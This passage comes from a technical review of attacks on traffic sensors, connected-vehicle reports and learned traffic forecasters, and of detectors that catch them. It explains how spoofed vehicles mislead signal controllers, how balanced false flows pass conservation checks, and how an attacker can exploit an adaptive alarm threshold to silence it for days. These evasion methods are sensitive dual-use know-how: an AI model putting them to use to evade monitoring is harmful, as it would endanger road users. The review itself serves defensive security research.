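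These leads hardly grow as a share of the error. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, VetTraffic's error is 18% or 19% lower at every attack width. Its error also gets much worse as the attack spreads, reaching 32.8 mph for STGCN, compared with 12.6 mph for the attack it trained on. The detector still helps against wider versions of the same attack but doesn't stop them, and a differently shaped attack would be a harder test.

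To measure how much the traffic residuals contribute, Zhang replaced the detector with a plain one that does not use them. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, adversarial training alone gave an error of 14.2 mph, the plain detector 13.8 and the full one 11.8, so most of the improvement came from the residuals. On the PeMS-D4 vehicle counts, the plain detector did slightly better, with an error of 31.2 compared with 32.1 for the full one. This may be because averaging neighbours suits speeds but gives misleading residuals for counts where roads merge or divide, though the experiment didn't test this. A detector for count data could use the sum of the incoming flows instead, if the ramps have sensors.

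### A false slowdown on a Bay Area freeway

Zhang worked through one attack on Graph WaveNet using PEMS-BAY data. Traffic was moving freely on a five-sensor corridor when the attacker lowered the reported speeds from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, a drop that could pass for the start of ordinary congestion. The true speed during the forecast period was 68.1 mph. The travel times below assume the corridor is five miles long.

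| | Forecast speed (mph) | Error (mph) | Time for five miles (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | – | 4.4 |
| No defence | 31 | 37.1 | 9.7 |
| Adversarial training on this attack | 53.9 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| VetTraffic | 60.3 | 7.8 | 5.0 |

Without a defence, the forecaster predicted a severe jam from a 10 mph dip in speed. With adversarial training, the predicted journey was still 26% too long, which Zhang considers enough to trigger rerouting. VetTraffic reduced the error to 13%.

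A forecast that simply repeated the false reading would have predicted 58.6 mph and been wrong by 9.5 mph, which is better than the adversarially trained forecaster and not much worse than VetTraffic. Much of the error in this example comes from the forecaster amplifying a small change, so an operator could also limit how far a forecast may depart from recent speeds. The limit would have to be loose enough to allow for real jams, which can form quickly.

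The suspicion score on the corridor rose from 0 to 1. The readings were well below what the neighbouring sensors implied and too smooth over time. A fixed penalty on abrupt change would have rewarded that smoothness, but the trained network had learned that real readings jitter. The score rose only on the five corridor sensors, although the attacker had also altered the ones next to them, so an operator investigating an alarm should also check sensors near the flagged ones.

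In Zhang's tests the score did not flag genuine slow traffic, and an attacker who also tried to keep it low gained little.

### When the vehicle is the only witness

Comparing neighbours works for fixed sensors because an attacker usually controls only some of them. But a connected vehicle, which broadcasts its position and speed by radio, is often the only source of data about itself. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) showed that one such vehicle can mislead a signal controller sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. As long as many cars lack radios, the controller estimates each queue from the connected vehicle stopped farthest back. A vehicle that falsely reports having stopped far down the road can therefore make the controller give a long, nonexistent queue green time that real drivers need.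 In simulations of a real junction, the most damaging version of the attack increased total delay by 133% to 193%.

The messages carried valid digital signatures, which prove who sent a message but not that its contents are true. Chen and colleagues concluded that checks on the vehicle's own data were unlikely to work, because an attacker can invent a journey that looks normal. Ying, Feng and colleagues similarly note in *Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks* (2024) that checking whether position and speed agree misses false journeys that stay within a car's physical limits. Chen and colleagues recommended comparing the reports with data from sensors that the road operator controls.

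### Extending a camera's view with a car-following rule

In 2023, Shen, Wan and colleagues built such a check in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. A roadside camera can verify vehicles in view, but its range is typically only about 100 metres. The radios reach 300 metres or more, so an attacker can claim to be beyond the camera's range.

To check those reports, the detector uses what the researchers call traffic invariants, rules that normal driving generally follows. The main one is Newell's car-following model, in which each driver copies the movement of the car ahead, a little later and a little farther back:

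gap = speed × τ + d.

Here τ is the driver's reaction time, typically 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, and *d* is the spacing in a standing queue, typically 6.0 to 9.6 metres. Suppose τ is 1.5 seconds and *d* is 7.5 metres. If the last car in the camera's view is 85 metres from the junction and travelling at 10 metres a second, the next car should be 22.5 metres behind it, at 107.5 metres. A connected car that reports 110 metres gets a suspicion score of 2.5. The detector then moves away from the junction, estimating each vehicle's position from the one ahead.

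Ordinary cars beyond the camera's range would leave gaps in this chain, so the detector infers their earlier positions once they come into view.

A car with no vehicle close ahead should be driving at the free-flow speed, and the detector converts any difference from that speed into a distance. The printed formula is flawed because it adds *d* to the signed speed difference times τ before taking the absolute value. With the same τ and *d*, a car that correctly reports the free-flow speed scores 7.5, while one that falsely reports driving 5 metres a second slower scores zero. Taking the absolute value of the speed difference before adding *d* would fix this.

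The researchers tested the detector in a traffic simulator, using the layout and traffic levels of a real junction. The attacking vehicle had the highest suspicion score in 89% to 93% of attacked cases and was always among the top five. Some honest drivers also scored highly, mostly because they were changing lanes, which the car-following rule does not cover. The detector therefore removes each of the five highest-scoring vehicles in turn and recalculates the signal plan. It flags a vehicle if removing it reduces the estimated total delay by more than a set percentage.

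Lowering that percentage catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The table gives the miss rate at several false-alarm rates. Each case is one set of vehicle reports used to plan the signals.

| Share of vehicles connected | 7% false alarms | 5% | 3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 21.5% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 30.4% |

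The perfect result at 100% is for a different attack, in which the vehicle falsely reports a late arrival instead of a long queue, so it doesn't show that detection becomes perfect once every car has a radio. The controller plans its signals roughly once or twice a minute, so even a 7% false-alarm rate means between four and nine false alarms an hour at a single junction. Shen and colleagues suggest combining the results of several plans, which should help because the attack takes about 18 minutes to cause serious congestion.

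Many of the false alarms occur when a driver stops in an empty lane while waiting to cut into the queue beside it, and the controller wrongly treats that lane as full. Removing the driver's report improves the signal plan, although the driver is honest. Ignoring the report for one plan would do no harm, but it would be a mistake to revoke the vehicle's certificate, a response that the researchers mention for confirmed attackers.

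The table assumes perfect cameras. Adding realistic errors of 1.7 metres in position and 1.47 metres a second in speed, or errors three times as large, made little difference because damaging reports usually put the vehicle more than 18 metres from where it should have been. Running the detector live, with only six seconds to wait for hidden cars, raised the false-alarm rate by at most five percentage points at the same detection rate.

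### Poor sensors can still settle a dispute

The trusted source need not be very accurate. Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues studied navigation services that receive reports from "ghost" cars, which exist only in an attacker's messages, in *Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks*. Each real car also reports the vehicles it detects nearby, and a solver finds every group of cars whose reports could all be honest. A traffic-flow model extends the readings of a few noisy road loops to the rest of the network. The service then accepts the reports from the group whose average speed is closest to the loop-based estimate.

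Suppose one group of cars reports 90 km/h on a highway and another reports 20, while the loops imply 70. The loop estimate is 20 km/h too low, but it is still closer to 90 than to 20, so the service chooses the first group and uses its more accurate speed. Outnumbering the real cars doesn't help the attacker, because the service ignores group size when it chooses.

Shoukry and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on rush-hour traffic in Bologna. When ghosts made up 80% of the reported cars, an unprotected service sent all the vehicles it was routing onto side roads, and their average journey took almost an hour, compared with a few minutes when the service used the loop check.

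Huang, Feng and Liu (2021), in *A data-driven method for falsified vehicle trajectory identification by anomaly detection*, object that checks like this need sensors that many places do not have. They instead group vehicles by driving behaviour and treat the largest group as honest. The method detected more than 97% of false journeys in simulation, with between 25% and 100% of vehicles connected. It would fail if ghosts formed the largest group, as they could in the Bologna attack. Huang and colleagues argue that this is unlikely where every vehicle needs its own digital certificate, but phone-based navigation does not require one.

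### Detecting an attack from the drivers it diverts

Road sensors can also reveal a false map even if nobody compares their readings with it. If ghost cars make a route look slow, real drivers avoid it, and the sensors record the change. Sun, Luo and Chen (2023), in *Online transportation network cyber-attack detection based on stationary sensor data*, used this effect in a simulation of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The simulated attackers made their own routes look between 30% and 300% slower so that other drivers would leave them empty.

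The main detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress normal readings and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The researchers trained it on 70 days of attack-free flows and speeds from 50 roads, recorded every five minutes, and set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. Over 100 runs, its F1 score for identifying attacks averaged 96%. In one example run, it missed 12 of 360 attacked intervals and falsely flagged 5 of 360 normal ones.

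In a more realistic test, where attacks were rare, the false-alarm rate was 1.3%, or nearly four false alarms a day for the whole city. The rate was 1.5% when the simulation included bad weather and crashes, but the training data for that test contained similar events. Disruptions of a kind absent from the training data could well cause more false alarms.

Sun and colleagues also tried a statistical model that needs far less data, only 200 intervals, 20 of which must be known attacks. It had an F1 score of 89.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, but it was sensitive to the starting threshold. In their example, −50 worked, −60 always gave a false alarm, and −40 never gave an alarm.

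This approach cannot prevent the first harm, because the sensors show nothing until drivers have changed route. It may also miss small manipulations that divert few people. The study covers one simulated city, and its attackers do not adapt to the detector. It also assumes that the sensors never break down, which is optimistic because many of California's traffic sensors do.

### Street cameras and a live traffic map

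In *Digital Eyes on the Road*, Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (2026) compared vehicle counts with road speeds, using real data from Manhattan. City cameras supplied the counts every 15 seconds, and the navigation company TomTom supplied the speed on each road as a fraction of its free-flow speed. The two measures are related because the number of vehicles in a camera's view reflects density, and slow traffic is usually dense, so a map that shows a jam where a camera shows few vehicles is suspicious.

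For each camera, the researchers learned how the count normally relates to the congestion the map shows on nearby roads. The detector ignores small differences and cases where the map shows less congestion than expected. It adds up the remaining excess over a moving window and raises an alarm when the total is well above that camera's normal level. The window stops a single bad image from causing an alarm.

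To simulate an attack, the researchers raised TomTom's congestion figure by a fixed amount from 26 April 2025 until the data ended on 29 April. Raising it by 0.01 triggered the alarm at 18.8% of cameras, 0.05 at 91.5% and 0.10 at about 99%. These are small changes. On a street with a free-flow speed of 25 mph, 0.05 is a slowdown of 1.25 mph, and an attacker would need to fake a much larger slowdown to divert traffic. But the false congestion lasted for days, and a fake jam that lasted an hour would give the detector much less time to accumulate evidence.

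The results cover 223 cameras. Tavori and colleagues excluded another 42 because their feeds were unstable and could cause alarms without an attack. Counting those 42 as unprotected lowers the detection rate at 0.05 from 91.5% to 77%. Excluding them also removed the most likely sources of false alarms, so the test gives little evidence of how often a typical city camera would raise a false alarm.

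Where a camera is missing, the researchers suggest using the five nearest cameras. If the map shows heavy congestion but none of them is busy, the report is suspicious. They tested this by ignoring working cameras one at a time. At the median location, at least one neighbour was busy in 96.7% of the periods when the ignored camera was busy. The average was 91.3%, and the method did worst near bridges and tunnels, where the relevant neighbours may be in another borough.

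These figures show that real congestion would seldom look suspicious, but not that fake congestion would. In rush hour, at least one of five nearby cameras probably shows heavy traffic anyway, so a false jam on the unwatched street would look genuine.

### What makes a source independent

Comparing two traffic maps would reveal little if both used reports from the same phones, since the same ghost cars would appear in each. Separate equipment is better, but it can also be compromised. Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the loops, while Al Faruque, Moghaddas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Sensor Threats and Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Traffic Controllers*, found loops vulnerable to cyber and physical attacks. A second source still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify both sources in the same place, at the same time and in matching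 ways.

All these cross-checks use fixed sensors as the reference for testing vehicle reports. Most freeway forecasters take their input from loops, so the loop data would have to be checked against phone speeds, which are easy to fake. When the two disagree, the operator would need a third source, such as a camera, to decide which to believe. If the loops record counts as well as speeds, the operator can also use the test by Canepa and colleagues, which adds a conservation check.

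The cross-checks were also built to protect signal controllers and navigation maps, so their detection rates don't measure how much forecast error they would prevent. That would be fairly simple to measure with the Manhattan data by training a forecaster on the TomTom speeds, attacking it, and recording the largest error an attacker can cause before the cameras raise an alarm.

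## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an alarm

Most of these checks produce a number, such as a conservation residual or a suspicion score, so someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. CaV-detect's written rule sets it at zero. That can work on a finished archive with inequalities that leave plenty of slack, but not on noisy live counts. If the counters at a junction miscount by 3%, the totals for 1,800 vehicles can differ by about 50 without any tampering. The Melbourne score is above zero in every hour of the year, so a zero threshold would flag them all.

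A common alternative is to flag anything more than a few standard deviations from the average. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tried this in Melbourne, a limit of three standard deviations flagged 4.7% of clean hours, compared with about 0.3% if the errors had followed a bell curve. A limit of five flagged 0.6%. Pedestrian counts have many more extreme values than a bell curve, so the number of standard deviations is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect.

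### Ranking the scores from a clean period

Conformal calibration takes the limit directly from past scores. The operator collects *n* scores from a period believed to be free of attacks, sorts them and chooses a target false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

Melbourne's calibration period, July to December 2022, contains 4,416 hours. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 0.99 × 4,417 = 4,372.83, which rounds up to 4,373. The threshold is therefore the 4,373rd smallest score, and 43 clean hours have higher scores.

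If the next hour is also clean and does not differ systematically from the calibration hours, its score is equally likely to take any of the 4,417 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top 44, which has a probability of just under 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, but a 1% target needs at least 99 calibration scores. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the alarm can never go off.

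Calibration controls only the false alarm rate. A detector that gave each hour a random score would also meet its 1% target, but it would be useless for detecting attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) points out that a conformal threshold does not prove that attacks can be separated from normal data.

### Adjusting to drift

Foot traffic changes with the seasons and from year to year, so later hours differ systematically from the calibration hours. With the threshold fixed in 2022, the Melbourne detector flagged 2.4% of clean hours in 2023 and 2024 instead of 1%. That is about 210 false alarms a year instead of 88.

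The remedy comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their rule adjusts the level used to choose the threshold after every observation:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − e(t)).

Here α is the target, α(t) is the current level, and γ is the step size. In a detector, e(t) is 1 if the alarm went off and 0 if it did not. An alarm lowers the level, which raises the threshold, while a quiet hour raises the level and lowers the threshold. With a 1% target, it takes 99 quiet hours to offset one alarm, so the threshold settles where about one hour in 100 causes an alarm.

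A larger step lets the threshold follow changes faster but makes it swing more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 and a target miss rate of 10% to predict ranges for stock-market volatility. The miss rate of their adaptive ranges stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed ranges failed.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues combined this rule with a rolling buffer of recent scores and used the buffer to recalculate the threshold about once a day. The false-alarm rate fell to 1.1% and stayed between 0.8% and 1.4% as conditions drifted, compared with 1.1% to 4.1% for the fixed calibration. However, the 1% target now applies only to the long-run average and is not guaranteed for any particular hour.

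### The pandemic without an attacker

The researchers also ran the detectors on the pandemic period they had left out of training, when pedestrian counts fell roughly tenfold. Nobody was attacking the system, so every alarm in this test is false. GDN and MtsCID are existing learned detectors.

| Method | Hours flagged, first month | Hours flagged, whole period | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard deviations | 83% | 36% | never |
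| GDN | 71% | 29% | 94 days |
| Fixed conformal threshold | 68% | 27% | 88 days |
| MtsCID | 64% | 24% | 71 days |
| Adaptive conformal threshold | 42% | 6% | 19 days |

The adaptive threshold did best, but it flagged 42% of hours in the first month, or about 300 hours of false alarms. Given its 6% average, it flagged about 4% of hours after that, four times the target. Melbourne went in and out of lockdown during this period, which may have set off new alarms after the first recovery.

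The model had no information about public health orders. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say that, in the first few days, an operator could not have told from the data whether such a collapse was real or came from an attacker scaling down many counters together. The operator would have needed outside information, such as the news.

### How a lasting attack can become normal

The update rule counts every alarm as an error, so a correct alarm during an attack raises the threshold just as a false one would. Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of errors approaches the target whatever the data. If an attack lasts long enough, the alarm will therefore go off in only about 1% of hours, the same as with no attack.

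This could happen quickly. With a 1% target and a step of 0.005, three alarms in a row push the level from 0.01 to −0.00485. The threshold is infinite while the level is below zero, so nothing can set off the alarm for about 97 hours, until the level returns to zero. An attacker could provoke three alarms and then have four days without any. The Melbourne detector must have used a much smaller step or capped the threshold, because otherwise it would have flagged only a few hours in the first month of the pandemic.

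The rolling buffer can also cause the detector to treat an attack as normal. If the buffer holds half a year of scores and keeps the flagged hours, 44 hours of high-scoring false data are enough to fill the top 1%. The threshold then rises to the lowest of the attack's scores, and it keeps rising as more false data arrive.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues do not discuss this weakness. They warn about an attacker who corrupts the archived calibration data, but they present quick adaptation as a reason for operators to trust the system. Their detection times would not reveal the problem either, because they measure only the time to the first alarm. In the pandemic replay, the threshold adapted to the collapse in about 19 days, and an attacker who imitated that collapse could expect it to adapt about as quickly.

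Other work treats the same behaviour as an advantage. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for industrial signals that flags a change and then quickly adapts to the abnormal data, which reduces the number of alarms. That is reasonable if somebody always investigates the first alarm. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) had already shown that an attacker can easily mislead a detector that keeps retraining on unverified recent data, unless the operator adds further constraints.

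*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when the adaptive rule receives wrong reports of its own errors. Wrong reports in opposite directions can cancel out, but an imbalance pushes the threshold away from its proper value. Treating correct alarms as mistakes always pushes it upwards. One of the paper's remedies discards feedback that is impossible at the current threshold, but it wouldn't help here because the alarm did go off and only its interpretation is wrong.

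A better fix would be to count an alarm as a mistake only after someone confirms it was false, and to keep flagged hours out of the buffer until then. Deleting those hours permanently would keep removing the highest clean scores from the buffer, so the threshold would fall and false alarms would increase.

The operator could also run a fixed threshold alongside the adaptive one. If the fixed alarm continues after the adaptive one has stopped, either the city's traffic has changed or the adaptive threshold has adjusted to an attack. Another option is to use a separate detector for each known driving pattern, as Ghosh and Roy do. Fixed models can't adjust to an attack, but they would also have kept raising alarms during the pandemic, because nobody had prepared a model for it.

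### Flags on real congestion

Ordinary congestion is much more common than a pandemic, and a detector that mistook every rush hour for an attack would be useless. Encouragingly, when Zhang ran VetTraffic on the slowest quarter of clean inputs, it flagged none of them and gave them an average suspicion score of 0.01. It flagged between 62% and 100% of attacks.

The sample probably contains few sudden incidents, though. The slowest quarter of inputs is equivalent to six hours a day, so most of it must be regular congestion of the kind the detector saw in training. A crash can also fall outside the slowest quarter, because in its first few minutes one sensor may report a sharp drop in speed while its neighbours still report free-flowing traffic, which keeps the average speed high. A genuine event also looks most like a false reading in those minutes, since the sensor's speed changes abruptly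 and disagrees with its neighbours' speeds.

Zhang gives no separate result for incidents. A fair test would match the inputs to a log of crashes and road closures, then report the flag rate for the first 15 minutes of each incident. Until then, the 0% applies only to familiar slow traffic. It does not conflict with Melbourne's 42%, which came from conditions new to the detector.

### How many alarms are real

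A false-alarm rate of 1.1% on hourly data means about 96 false alarms a year. Whether an operator should believe a particular alarm also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker falsifies one hour in 10,000 and the detector catches 90% of those hours. Over a million hours, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked hours | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean hours | 10,999 | 988,901 | 999,900 |

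Only 90 of the 11,089 alarms, or 0.8%, are real. A detector that caught every adversarial input at the same false-alarm rate would raise this to 0.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, which is less than one false alarm a year.

The tendency to overlook this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a computer system that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one innocent record in 100,000. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly false. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most learned intrusion detectors still had false-alarm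 rates of around one in 100, about the same as the Melbourne detector.

The share of flagged hours that are real depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. One hour in 10,000 is less than an hour a year. If there were one week-long attack every year, and the detector flagged 90% of its hours, about 60% of flagged hours would be real, but the operator would still have to find a single attack among dozens of false alarms.

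More frequent data produce more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, a detector that runs every five minutes raises about three false alarms a day. If it tests each of PEMS-BAY's 325 sensors separately at that rate, it falsely flags three or four sensors every five minutes. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms on hourly data from 96 a year to about one if they were independent. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a storm or festival can raise the score for several hours.

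### Choosing the threshold by its costs

A 1% target is a convention, and the right rate depends on what each kind of error costs. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Detection of Faulty Traffic Sensors Used in Route Planning*, measured the cost in travel time. They predicted each of 40 Los Angeles road sensors from its ten nearest neighbours, and used the prediction in place of any reading they flagged. A false alarm costs the extra time drivers spend on a route chosen with the prediction instead of the correct reading. A missed fault costs the extra time on a route chosen with the wrong reading. Each sensor's threshold minimises

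false-alarm rate × cost × chance of no fault + miss rate × cost × chance of a fault.

Suppose drivers lose 20 hours in total to a false alarm and 500 to a missed fault. A low threshold flags 5% of sound readings and misses 10% of faulty ones, while a high threshold flags 1% and misses 30%. If the sensor is faulty 1% of the time, the expected loss per reading is 1.5 hours with the low threshold and 1.7 with the high one, so the low one is better. If it is faulty only 0.1% of the time, the losses are 1.05 and 0.35 hours, so the high one is better.

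This calculation suits faults better than attacks, because an attacker can adjust the size of the error to stay below the threshold. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) therefore chooses thresholds by finding the most damaging attack that each setting would let through. Lower thresholds limit the damage by forcing the attacker to stay closer to the system's real behaviour, but they can also cause more false alarms. The method compensates by raising some other sensors' thresholds. For a traffic forecaster, this would mean lower thresholds at the sensors that can change an important forecast and higher ones elsewhere.

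### What to do with flagged data

Withholding the forecast gives the most protection against a real attack, but it also does the most harm when the alarm is false. Many false alarms will come during storms, festivals and crashes, when people most need a forecast. In the first month of the pandemic, Melbourne would have gone without a forecast 42% of the time. An attacker could also stop the forecasts by deliberately triggering the alarm.

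Replacing the suspicious reading with a neighbour estimate keeps the forecast running, but a false alarm could remove a real crowd on a single street from the data. In Melbourne, the average error of such estimates was about half the median count. Ghafouri and colleagues could rely on neighbours because they assumed that few sensors fail at once, but an attacker may control all the sensors along a corridor.

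Replacing flagged readings with historical averages for the same hour and weekday keeps out today's false readings, provided the stored data are sound. It also removes everything unusual about today. Early in the pandemic, for example, the averages would have been about ten times too high. For crowd safety, this replacement is dangerous even when the alarm is right, because an attacker could hide a build-up just by setting off the alarm, and the forecaster would then receive the counts for a normal night.

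Discounting the flagged reading, as VetTraffic does, gives only partial protection, but it does the least harm when an alarm is false because the forecaster still receives the original value. Zhang found no loss of accuracy on clean data.

A human operator can look at a camera, phone someone nearby or check for a road closure. Two false alarms a week are manageable, but checking an alarm may take longer than the five minutes before the next forecast. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the operator does next. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) models operators as responding to an attack by reconfiguring traffic control, which could delay drivers if the alarm is false.

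It therefore makes sense to start with responses that are easy to reverse. A navigation service could give the flagged reading less weight while someone investigates. A crowd-safety team should see the original count, the forecast and a warning that either may be wrong, because hiding a real surge could lead to deaths.

### Broken or attacked

Most alarms caused by bad readings will probably come from broken sensors, since traffic sensors break down often. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), which covers industrial control systems, reports that most methods for detecting sensor attacks cannot tell an attack from a fault. One method it describes allows for temporary faults, such as a GPS receiver giving bad positions in a tunnel, but doesn't handle permanent faults or an attacker who imitates a temporary one.

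The pattern of errors can help distinguish a fault from an attack. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated two typical faults, a steady overcount of 3% to 7% from a badly set sensor and an undercount of 7% to 13% from a saturated one. Such faults usually affect one device and are unrelated to the forecast. Errors are much more suspicious when they appear in several sensors together and all make one route look slow. But a shared power or network failure can also affect several devices at once.

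Physical evidence is more reliable. A technician can count passers-by for an hour and compare the result with the device's display and the value the city received. If the display is right but the received value is wrong, the data changed in transit, and the operator should check every other counter that uses the same gateway. If the display is wrong too, the sensor may be broken or someone may be tampering with it on site, so the technician should repeat the test after repairing or replacing it.

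The forecaster's response to an alarm does not need to wait for the diagnosis, because a wrong reading does the same harm whatever its cause. If the cause was a fault, the other sensors can stay in use, but if it was an attack, the operator has to suspect every device the attacker could have reached, including those that never set off an alarm.

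## False inputs that satisfy the balance

Some false readings balance exactly, so a balance check cannot catch them, however low its alarm threshold. The simplest case is a loop of three one-way streets, with a counter on each street and a car park at each of the junctions A, B and C. In one hour, 20 vehicles leave the car park at B, 10 enter the one at A and 10 enter the one at C.

| Street | True count | False count |
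|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50 | 60 |
| B to C | 70 | 80 |
| C to A | 60 | 70 |

In the true counts, 50 vehicles arrive at B by road, 20 join from the car park and 70 leave. In the false counts, 60 arrive, 20 join and 80 leave, so B still balances, as do the other two junctions. The attacker has added ten fictitious vehicles that drive round the loop without entering or leaving it.

### The undetectable set

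Linear algebra gives an exact description of such changes. Let *f* be the list of true flows, and let M be a table with a row for each junction and a column for each street:

| | A to B | B to C | C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +1 | −1 |

An entry is +1 if the street leads into the junction and −1 if it leads out. The conservation residuals are r = Mf − s, where *s* lists the net number absorbed at each junction. If an attacker adds a list of changes *c* to the flows, the residuals become

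M(f + c) − s = r + Mc.

A false change c therefore leaves the balance residuals unchanged exactly when Mc = 0. For c = (10, 10, 10), every row of Mc is 10 − 10 = 0. For c = (10, 0, 0), the residual changes by −10 at A and +10 at B, so a check could catch it.

A connected network with *m* segments and *n* junctions has m − n + 1 independent solutions of Mc = 0, each of which is a loop that false traffic can go round. The three streets have 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 such loop. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so the balance does not limit the size of the false change. But no count can fall below zero, so the attacker can take at most 50 vehicles off this loop, and a check that compares each reading with a prediction may flag a sudden jump.

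An attacker also has to leave the honest counters' readings unchanged. On the fully metered loop, a single honest counter is enough to prevent the attack. But if only the street from A to B has a counter, an attacker who controls it can add ten vehicles there, and the operator cannot rule out ten more on the other two streets. In general, the undetectable set contains every *c* for which

Mc = 0, and (Hc)ᵢ = 0 for every honest counter *i*,

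where H is the table that converts flows into readings. Unmetered car parks enlarge the set in the same way as missing counters, because invented vehicles can come out of one and disappear into another. The maximum-flow test on the city grid has the same limit.

### Counting the hidden patterns in Melbourne

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues worked out the size of this set for Melbourne's pedestrian counters. If an attacker controls κ of the 58 counters, the walking patterns that leave the honest ones unchanged have

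9,842 − (58 − κ)

independent directions, one for each street segment minus one for each honest counter. With one compromised counter, that is 9,785. Conservation at the 4,013 junctions can remove at most 4,012 of them, because the last junction must balance if all the others do. The law therefore removes at most 41.0% of the directions. With 20 compromised counters the figure is 40.9%, so it hardly depends on how much the attacker controls.

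The researchers warn that this count limits the directions a false input can take, but not the damage it can do. The count is also of very little use for assessing false readings, because 9,784 of the 9,785 directions change no reading. They only reroute people along streets without counters, such as around the other side of a block. Only one direction involves the compromised counter, and we can't tell from the 41% whether conservation removes it.

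The dimension count also leaves out the effect of the compromised counters' prediction errors on the score. The published formula includes all 58 counters, and the detector without conservation uses those errors to catch replayed counts. The attacker therefore has less freedom than the dimension count suggests, but the extra restriction comes from prediction rather than conservation.

### Why any set of two-way counts can balance

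Conservation does not rule out any false readings, because Melbourne's archived counts add the two walking directions together. The half-each-way argument from the section on sparse counters can be checked against three of the paper's equations. One defines a counter's reading as the sum of the flows in the two directions of its street. Another sets arrivals minus departures at a junction equal to the net number absorbed there, and the third applies the same rule to the whole network.

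Under these equations, adding the same number of people in each direction raises the reading without changing the residual at either end of the street. The attacker can do this at each compromised counter independently.

Lowering a count takes more care because a flow can't be negative. Suppose 100 people walk east along a street and 20 walk west, and the attacker changes the count from 120 to 60. Taking 30 off each direction would leave −10 people walking west. But all 60 could have walked east, with another 20 going east around the block on a street without a counter. The net movement is still 80 people east, so every junction balances.

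Conservation alone cannot rule out any set of counts if the streets without counters still connect the whole network. Everyone who enters or leaves a building can travel along those streets, while each metered street carries half its reported count in each direction, so its flows cancel. But where people can reach a place only by a metered street, the count must be at least the net number of people absorbed there.

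Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues correctly describe conservation as a fact about the street map that does not depend on the model's weights, but their conclusion that an attacker "cannot simply learn around it" does not cover false counts that already satisfy it. They also say that conservation helps to identify the unmeasured split between directions. An even split always balances, so conservation cannot identify the split alone, and the model must also rely on what it has learned about how people move.

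The detector must also depend on how the model estimates flows, since it tests those learned estimates. A false count raises the alarm if the model spreads the correction over nearby streets in a way that doesn't balance, even though a different, balanced estimate would have fitted the same counts perfectly. The measured reduction in damage shows that this can work. But an attacker who has the weights can learn how the model responds and look for false counts that it will turn into balanced flows.

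### Traffic that someone stages

An attacker who moves real devices doesn't need to calculate false counts that balance. In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert describes how 99 smartphones, pulled along a street in a handcart, created a false traffic jam on Google Maps. Every phone that left one stretch of road entered the next, so a balance check on phones would have found nothing wrong.

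Comparing the phone data with road loops or cameras would have worked better, because the loops would not have counted 99 vehicles and a camera would not have shown a queue. These comparisons fail if the attacker drives 99 real cars slowly, because every sensor then correctly reports slow traffic. The forecast can still be wrong, since a forecaster that has learned how ordinary jams develop may predict an hour of congestion from cars that all turn off after ten minutes.

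Ali and colleagues studied how many devices this kind of attack would need on the Beijing grid. Their physical attacker could query the forecaster at most 20 times. The results cover attacks with up to 15,000 devices, nearly half the number of taxis that produced the original Beijing data, although the paper's description of the set-up only goes up to 10,000.

Ali and colleagues' conclusion that the attack needs an impractical number of devices is doubtful, because they interpret their measure of success in two opposite ways. The measure is the average squared difference between the forecast and the attacker's target forecast, so a smaller value means a more successful attack. They read it that way when they compare digital attacks, but they define a smaller value as meaning a more robust forecaster. The physical attacks had smaller values than the digital ones, which they took as evidence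 that physical attacks are harder. According to the formula, the physical attacks came closer to their target. The two experiments may have used different targets, which would make the values impossible to compare, but either way the results do not establish how many devices an attacker needs.

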